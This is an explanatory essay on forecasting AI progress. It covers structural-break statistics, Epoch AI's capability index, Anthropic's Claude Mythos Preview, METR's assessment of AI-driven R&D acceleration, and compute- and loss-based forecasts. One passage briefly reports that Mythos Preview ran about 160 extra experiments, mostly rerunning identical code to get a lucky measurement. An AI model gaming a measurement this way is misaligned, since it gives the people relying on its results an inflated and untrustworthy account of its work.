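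Two further problems affect nearly every AI indicator. First, Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variables keep the same average and spread throughout. Time, the explanatory variable in a trend line, doesn't, so trends need their own thresholds. Second, the errors may persist. Suppose each new record adds 3 points on average, sometimes 1 and sometimes 6, and every later model builds on what came before. A run of sixes will look like a steeper slope even though the average gain hasn't changed. Economists say such a series has a "unit root". Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish a unit root from a broken trend among the major advances of the previous fifteen years. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change of slope that work whether errors fade or persist, but these also need a reasonably long series.

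### Penalties for extra parameters

A more flexible curve will always fit old data at least as well as a special case of it, so analysts often subtract something for flexibility. Two common scores are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k and BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit, k is now the total number of parameters and n is again the number of points. Lower is better. With more than seven points, BIC has the heavier penalty.

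Epoch AI used both AIC and BIC in an analysis of the ECI up to December 2025. It took the 17 models that had set records since December 2021, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and fitted two line segments that met at the break. The best date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Compared with a single line, the two segments lowered −2 ln L by about 9.2. The penalty for their two additional parameters was 4 under AIC and 2 × ln 17, or 5.7, under BIC. The model with a break therefore scored better by about 5.2 on AIC and 3.5 on BIC, which Epoch converts into ratios of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favor of the break.

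Those ratios are modest and probably too high, because both formulas treat the break date like any other parameter even though Epoch searched 5,000 candidates for it. When Epoch resampled the data, its 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, using an earlier version of the index. Progress became 1.95 times faster, just short of the doubling they required for an acceleration.

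A bigger difficulty is that this analysis cannot show whether 2024 brought a step or a change of slope. Epoch required the segments to meet, which sets c to zero and rules out a step. That restriction may also explain why the break falls in April, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's September 2026 update fits reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, and its reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February. Segments that have to meet will tend to break near that point, so the April date may not reflect anything that happened that month.

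### Epoch AI's test on later data

Another way to catch a misleadingly good fit is to fit the curve to early data and compare its forecasts with later data. The forecasts are usually somewhat less accurate than the fit. In the textbook chapter's example, a model's typical error was 2.39 percentage points of GDP growth on the data used to fit it and 2.67 on later data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, ran this kind of test on four measures. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. The study compared eight curves:

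- one straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break, if BIC favoured having one
- five curves that bend upwards, from a very slight bend to a hyperbola like the one that fitted the Royal Navy's ships

For the ECI, Epoch fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far off its forecasts were. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until the end of the series. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between records so that more frequent releases can't be mistaken for faster progress.

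On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best, and there was no sign of acceleration.

WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this sort of task. The other three measures consist largely of checkable mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning much better, so the acceleration may be real but narrow. WeirdML is weak evidence that it is narrow, though, because the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

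The study is better evidence that progress sped up than of what shape the speed-up took. On any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves forecast about as well as the separate lines. Though they describe the past similarly, they imply different futures. Two straight lines imply one change of pace and then steady progress, while an exponential rise in the ECI implies a pace that keeps increasing. Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

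Hindsight is a problem here too, because Epoch chose its eight curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived and that scores had risen quickly afterwards. Testing on later data protects against fitting noise too closely, but it doesn't remove hindsight from the choice of where to split the models. Hansen's oil shock example has the same problem, but it is milder here because reasoning models were a new way of building AI, and someone who had never seen the scores could have proposed them as a dividing line.

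Data that arrived after the study are a fairer test. The September update's slopes of 14 and 6 points a year have a ratio of about 2.3, in line with the April result. A short stretch of data can easily mislead, however. No model had set a new record since Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and by 1 September the best score was 2.7 points below the trend line. That gap could have suggested a slowdown, but Claude Fable 5.2's record score ten weeks later would have suggested the opposite. The new score may not be strictly comparable with the September line, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the statistical method behind the ECI on 4 November, a week before the newsletter that reported the score.

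### Was the 2024 break a one-time boost?

In the regression, a change of slope is permanent, but a faster pace can end. The main rival explanation of the 2024 break is that developers scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base. They had been spending most of their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. When reinforcement learning turned out to produce good reasoning, they could increase its share much faster than their total compute was growing. That share can go from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, but it can't exceed 100%. Once it stops rising, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute does, and progress should return to something like its old rate, from a higher level.

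This explanation needs two breaks, with the slope rising by d at τ₁ and falling by d at τ₂. The lasting gain is d × (τ₂ − τ₁). In the invented example, 18 months of doubled slope would leave the indicator permanently 22.5 points above the old line, or 18 months ahead of it. On a chart covering several decades, this would look like a step. Until τ₂, though, the data are identical to those from a lasting change of slope, so no statistical test can distinguish the two.

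If reinforcement learning caught up quickly, the total gain should be small, perhaps less than a year of progress. The gain on the ECI is larger than that. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was almost three years ahead of the extrapolated trend for non-reasoning models. That figure is probably too high, because Epoch starts the trend at GPT-4, which was itself a large advance. The next record came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. Starting at such a high point makes the slope too shallow. If the trend is instead 8.3 points a year, as in Epoch's longer series, the lead is still nearly two years.

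METR's horizons are more compatible with a small boost. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, which the 2019–2025 trend would have reached around August, so it was about six months early. Given the interval around the 12-hour estimate, the model could have been anywhere from two months late to almost two years early, so this result hardly tests the idea. The trend also includes models from 2024 and 2025, so the baseline already includes some of any boost.

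There is some evidence that reasoning caused the recent speedup. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. These horizons doubled only about every 373 days, and the best models in 2026 had reached a little over three minutes. We would expect this if most of the recent speedup comes from models working through problems at length. The evidence is not very strong, because the 95% interval of 167 to 691 days includes METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days.

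If reasoning did cause the break, what happens next depends on how much further reasoning can improve. Ge and colleagues model base models and reasoning as separate S-curves. They put the turning point for base models just after the first reasoning model came out, and they projected that reasoning would reach its own turning point in the near future. After that, their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of the same size occurs.

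A single jump in September 2024 seems unlikely, since the reasoning models' records stayed on the steeper line for the next 21 months. A longer, temporary boost that hasn't ended is still possible, and its end would take time to notice. If progress had returned to about 6 points a year in September 2026, new records would not fall below Epoch's 90% range, extended at its current rate, until about March 2027.

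Even when a break is well established, a long forecast based on it is unreliable. In the lecture notes, Hansen advises splitting the data at the break, forecasting from the later part and adding judgment, which is roughly how Epoch produces its trend line. But in 1992 he had asked how anyone who accepts that events can shift a slope can rule out more such events. Those events could slow the trend or accelerate it again.

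### Evidence from outside the curve

When a step and a change of slope fit the data equally well, it helps to ask what would have to happen for the same gain to come again next year. The Swedish chess list rose in 2008 partly because the raters moved some programs to a faster computer. They could repeat that only by buying another computer, so nobody should have extrapolated that part of the rise. The growing share of reinforcement learning in training has the same kind of limit. Better reinforcement learning methods don't have an obvious limit, and neither does AI that helps find them, because each improvement could make the next one easier. Knowing the cause of a gain can therefore considerably shift the odds between a step and a change of slope.

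A break that appears in several series at once is less likely to be an accident of measurement, provided the series are separate. Casini and Perron mention a good example from climate research. Temperature and radiative forcing (the change in the balance of energy reaching and leaving the Earth) are measured differently but physically connected, and the trends in both appear to have changed slope around 1960. Researchers developed a formal test of whether the two breaks share a date.

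The AI series are much less independent. The ECI, METR's horizons and Epoch's mathematics index cover many of the same models, which the same few companies trained with similar goals. If each series favoured a break by 5 to 1 and the three were independent, together they would favour it by 125 to 1. If all three mostly reflect the same progress on checkable problems, the combined ratio is not much higher than 5 to 1. A matching break in a quite different kind of work would add more evidence than one in another mathematics benchmark.

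Whether a faster pace will last also depends on how much developers spent to achieve it. If their spending grew at its old rate while scores rose faster, they must have been getting more out of each dollar, and that could continue without larger budgets. If spending itself sped up, the faster pace should last only as long as budgets keep growing that quickly. The two are hard to separate in 2024 because, as Epoch notes, developers expanded reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer, all within a few months. Comparing older and newer models at the same cost per answer would help. If the steeper slope mostly disappeared, the gain would have come largely from spending more on each question, and customers' willingness to pay would limit how long it could last.

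## Was Claude Mythos Preview a single jump or the start of a faster trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. In Anthropic's tests, it also scored well above the trend set by the company's earlier models. At that point, a single jump and the start of a faster trend would have looked the same. Seven months later, data on unreleased models made a single jump look unlikely, but the cause of the faster progress is still disputed.

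### A score well above the line

Anthropic explained the measurement in the model's system card, the report of test results that a developer publishes with a new model. The company used Epoch AI's ECI method, added its own data, and called the result the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few tests and models link the two datasets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

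The AECI of Anthropic's best models had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. On the company's chart, Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scores about 153, and Mythos Preview scores about 161. The old trend would have added 2.6 points in the two months between them, so Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points, or four months, ahead of the trend.

The new score was very uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks, and got large error bars for this model. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

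### Why the speed-up was either 1.86 or 4.28 times

Anthropic measured the change of pace by fitting two straight segments to the scores and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

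Both calculations use the same scores but average the jump over different periods. Suppose Mythos Preview was a pure step of 5.4 points and nothing else changed. Over the two months since Opus 4.6, that step adds 32 points a year and triples the slope. Over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, it adds about 15 points a year and roughly doubles the slope. Over a full year it would add only 5.4, for a ratio of 1.35. (Anthropic's 4.28 is higher than this arithmetic gives, probably because the fitted line runs a little below Opus 4.6's actual score.)

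So the ratio of 4.28 was poor evidence that progress had become four times as fast. Any model a few months ahead of trend will produce a large ratio if the previous record came only two months earlier. If the slope has changed, the ratio should stay high over longer periods.

In April it was too early to tell a single jump from a faster trend. If the slope had doubled in October 2025, the AECI would have gained 15 or 16 points by April. The old rate plus a single step of 5.4 points would have given about 13, and the error bars were too large to detect that difference. By October 2026, the gain would be 31 points with a doubled slope and 21 with a single step. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether later models would continue the new trend.

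### Human research, a bigger model or a quirk of the tests?

Anthropic had a reason to look for the cause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, roughly to two years of progress in one. The company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

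Anthropic's most direct evidence was that people had made the advances it could identify. It interviewed those involved and concluded that the weaker models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that it could substantiate this evidence least in public, because the details were sensitive. Any AI help with building Mythos Preview would have come from its predecessors, so the score could not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research.

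Anthropic staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution, but when others looked into them, each contribution turned out to be smaller than claimed or different. After one optimisation job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. But in a test by outside partners, it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week.

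People outside Anthropic could only guess at the cause of the jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought two explanations were most plausible. The first was that the jump was a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and the second was an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A company can't keep making its models larger that fast, so the compute explanation implies a single jump. Todd also considered two explanations that imply lasting acceleration. The model might have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

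The tests might also have exaggerated the jump. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index included more coding and other tasks in which a model acts on its own, while Epoch's depended more on mathematics. Outsiders converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which was roughly on Epoch's trend. But a commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that the conversion started from Anthropic's own scores, so it wasn't a second measurement. Epoch AI separately checked about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in building working attacks, so the jump was real in at least one field.

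### Opus 4.7 and the old line

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and the new model's AECI score was back on the earlier trend line. This looked like good evidence for a single jump. If Anthropic's models were now improving by 67 points a year, Opus 4.7 should have scored a point or two above Mythos Preview, but it scored about five points below.

But the two models belong to different product lines. Opus models are smaller and cheaper, and companies that sell models in several sizes often release a weaker one after a stronger one. If Mythos Preview's lead came from its size, a smaller model should fall back toward the old trend whether or not the larger models keep improving faster. Nine days was also far too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its successor, although Anthropic had probably been using it internally for some time before announcing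 it.

Opus 4.7 was therefore evidence against only one version of the acceleration hypothesis, that progress had already sped up across all of Anthropic's models by February. It was compatible with both a single jump and a faster trend among the largest models, so the likelihood ratio between those two was close to 1. Anthropic also left it out of its slope calculation, which includes only models that set a new record.

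On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) reported that the next release, Claude Opus 4.8, was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, so it also could not be used to measure the new slope. That would require a series of later models that beat Mythos Preview, and no such series was public yet.

### How much was Claude helping?

A second line of evidence is an informal Slack poll in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. That would speed up AI progress fourfold only if progress depended on their work alone. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster coding doesn't provide more of it.

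Anthropic estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times larger. Todd cited a lower estimate of the productivity gain, around 1.6 times, from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, and thought this would speed up progress by about 1.2 times. The table extends both estimates, assuming that each doubling of productivity multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

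| Gain in researchers' productivity | Pace of progress, from Anthropic's estimate | Pace of progress, from Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 12× | 1.6× | 2.6× |

Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace requires a productivity gain of about 40 times, while Todd estimates only about 6 times. This disagreement matters as much as the one over how productive people had become.

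The polls were poor evidence for the productivity gain in any case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's own research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Todd noted that software engineers in one METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

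Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that coding agents must therefore have at least doubled each researcher's effective output, even though coding is only part of the job. For example, if coding and everything else contribute equally, and only the amount of code grows eightfold, a standard economic model predicts that output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him. By the estimates in the table, doubling researchers' output would make overall progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

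In September, Anthropic published a different kind of estimate in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its own models rated how much the company's AI research and development work relied on Claude. By those ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

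That extrapolation relies on about six months of data in which Claude models graded Claude's work. The share of work Claude does is also an imperfect guide to speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helped with work that people led.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

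By then, METR's staff were already working inside Anthropic, where they stayed from 12 August to 29 October. They published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. It also examined scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, improvements in algorithms and code output. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

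METR estimated that the AECI of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

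After considering all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader, vaguer work. The team had initially thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Most people on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data, although they still disagreed with one another.

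### What the unreleased models added

The unreleased models ruled out the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump after which progress returned to its old rate, as thezvi explains. Until the autumn, that view was reasonable for someone who looked only at public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Their scores continued on a steeper line than the old one, whereas after a single jump they should have risen along a line parallel to it.

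Anthropic's own estimates rose over the same period. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A forecaster with access only to public models would have had data several months old, and in this case the more recent data was needed to tell a single jump from a faster trend.

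The unreleased models do not rule out a jump combined with a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump alone could not explain the data, but that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit quite well. This combination is probably the best description. Mythos Preview was larger than its predecessors, which could have produced a one-time gain, and later models improved faster than the old trend. If so, METR's 1.9 is a little too high as a forecast, because METR counted part of a one-time jump as ongoing growth.

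### Did AI cause the faster pace?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This weakens the idea that Anthropic had temporarily bought faster progress with a larger budget. Mythos Preview's size could still have contributed, since a company can put an unusually large amount of compute into one model even when its total compute grows at the usual rate.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain and said it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Most of the help came from people using AI as an assistant, and AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact parts of model training on their own.

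METR also thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. Anthropic's explanation from April and METR's from November can therefore both be right. Human research could have produced the gains up to Mythos Preview, and help from AI could have kept progress at the new pace.

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic might have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). When the ECI sped up in 2024, the acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models continued to improve at their old rate. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, and the change is visible even in Epoch's public scores. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's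 acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

This would also explain why the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. We would expect that drop if Anthropic had been catching up with a change its rivals had already made. METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's finding about compute doesn't clearly show which explanation is right, because Anthropic could have moved more of its compute into reinforcement learning without its total compute growing faster.

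Still, nostalgebraist's argument is stronger against the 80% estimate than against the acceleration itself. It uses public scores, while METR also saw internal records of how Anthropic had made its gains. The public can't see most of those records.

### What outsiders can't check

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR warned that much of that material had several plausible interpretations and the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

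Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the redactions mean that the published AECI figures are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed it to show.

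The published part also has weaknesses. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. For example, if the earlier slope should have been 20 points a year instead of 15.5, a current slope of 29 would be only 1.45 times as steep. METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

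The productivity gains reported in staff polls had grown by October, when users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Based on the estimates in the earlier table, a real 12-fold gain would speed up progress by 1.6 to 2.6 times. METR's figures are consistent with that range, but this is weak confirmation because so many inputs are uncertain.

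### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR's second publication that day was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration under way at the time.

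Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. She reads the company's July policy as requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

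Both conditions are open to dispute. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If an earlier period was faster, the policy's ratio would be lower than 1.9. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, much of the increase isn't due to AI. That explanation also leads to a different prediction from Cotra's. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about constant, so if Anthropic has only made the same change later, its slope should now level off near 29 points a year. If Claude's help is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as Claude improves, unless Anthropic runs short of compute or good ideas. METR saw no sign of such a limit in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

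## Can a smoothly changing quantity predict sudden new abilities?

A forecaster who accepts that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before still doesn't know what next year's models will be able to do. In 2021, Karnofsky suggested tracking a driver of AI progress, as one might watch a thermometer before water boils. Forecasters have mostly used the computation used to train a model and, more recently, how well the model predicts text. Both change smoothly enough to project, at least for a while, but it is much harder to say which abilities a model will have at a given level of either.

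### Compute and the biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that compared AI with the brain to estimate the threshold for transformative AI. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, summarises her question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things humans do, and when somebody could afford it.

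Cotra assumed the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches 32 in about a billion seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations, the basis of her lowest anchor. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She put most of her probability between the two, on estimates based on how AI models learn. A brain-sized model would have to attempt a task an enormous number of times, and each attempt takes more computation if the model must work for hours or months before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

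She then projected when cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets would make such a training run affordable. Suppose the run needs ten billion times as much compute as anyone can afford today, which is about 33 doublings. If hardware and algorithms each get twice as good every 2.5 years and budgets double every two years, that makes 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, and the run becomes affordable in about 26 years.

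Cotra's full calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think training on short tasks might be enough.

Algorithmic progress now looks like the most mistaken input. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two or three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an estimate of nine months, from research on image recognition. Using nine months in the example above shortens the wait from 26 years to 15. Faster trends also make the forecast less sensitive to the boiling point. If the run needed a thousand times more compute, the slower forecast would lengthen by almost eight years, but the faster one by only four and a half.

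Raw compute has also been a poor gauge of ability. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far less. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, these include models that advanced the frontier. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4 (2023) is about 2 × 10²⁵. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs would have seen at most a fivefold increase from GPT-4 to these models, and would have had little reason to expect such a large difference in ability.

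None of this refutes Cotra's estimate of how much compute would be *sufficient*, since the 2026 models are not yet transformative AI. Karnofsky had expected her picture to be wrong in its details. He thought it unlikely that anybody would build transformative AI by blind trial and error in a single huge run, and he knew that the method left out obvious obstacles such as finding suitable training data. He used it to set bounds. By 2060 the biggest runs one could imagine needing would be affordable, so he would be mildly surprised if nobody had succeeded by then. He could sympathise with anyone who put the chance between 25% and 75% by 2060, or between 10% and 50% by 2036.

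Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, objected in the comments to the upper limit for 2036. Karnofsky had argued that an early date required several uncertain things to go right. Kokotajlo thought the same was true of a late date, because there were now several routes to dangerously powerful AI and all of them would have to fail. Karnofsky asked why that argument would not have worked equally well in 1970 or 1990. He granted that models were now within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's size, but said that GPT-3 had been out for more than a year and nobody seemed to have got it to do an economically important task much as a person would. His point was fair in November 2021. The following five years fit Kokotajlo's view better, though most of the change came from methods that nobody could have foreseen from estimates of brain size.

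### How well does a model predict the next word?

Pretraining loss is one step closer to ability than compute is, because it measures the result of using that compute. During pretraining, a language model reads a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Suppose it assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the next three tokens in the text. The losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the average is 1.07. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.9, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. The average loss is the natural log of the perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity.

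On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The last column below converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
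| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences in loss multiply over a long passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 per token gives the right 100 tokens a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

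OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, linked levels of loss to particular abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could benefit from writing out its reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. The abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that Pachocki calls transformative appeared once loss fell below 0.8. He argues that loss will stay informative when other tests don't, because the benchmarks used for GPT-2 were useless by GPT-4, while researchers have tracked loss throughout.

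### Why did loss start to fall seven times as fast?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two line segments to OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a developer would get from a loss of 0.76 to OpenAI's next window in five or six months, compared with around three years at the old rate.

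METR found this surprising because standard scaling laws suggest that the fall should slow down. The best-known law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. With the fitted exponents, of around 0.3, making both the model and its training text ten times larger removes roughly half of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.5 and the loss starts at 1.0, the first such increase takes it to 0.75, the second to about 0.63 and the third to about 0.56. Each costs a hundred times more compute than the last and achieves half as much. For loss to fall faster and faster, something besides steady growth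 in compute has to change.

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, which fits the timing. The user doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the default against which more exciting hypotheses should be judged.

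Older reporting supports the first half of this explanation. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by their latest large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop for an OpenAI flagship. Matching the earlier jumps would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, and perhaps half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve a model after pretraining. Epoch AI's researchers therefore expected a pause, with growth resuming at GPT-6. They predicted this in 2025, before anyone outside OpenAI could see the curve, which makes the catch-up explanation more credible than one invented afterward to fit it.

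If OpenAI was catching up, 0.022 a year is the wrong baseline, because it comes from the years when pretraining had stalled. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of 0.06 a year. The recent rate is 2.7 times that average, which is still fast but much less surprising than seven times 0.022. In that case, the rate should also drop once the backlog is used up, so a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than a year.

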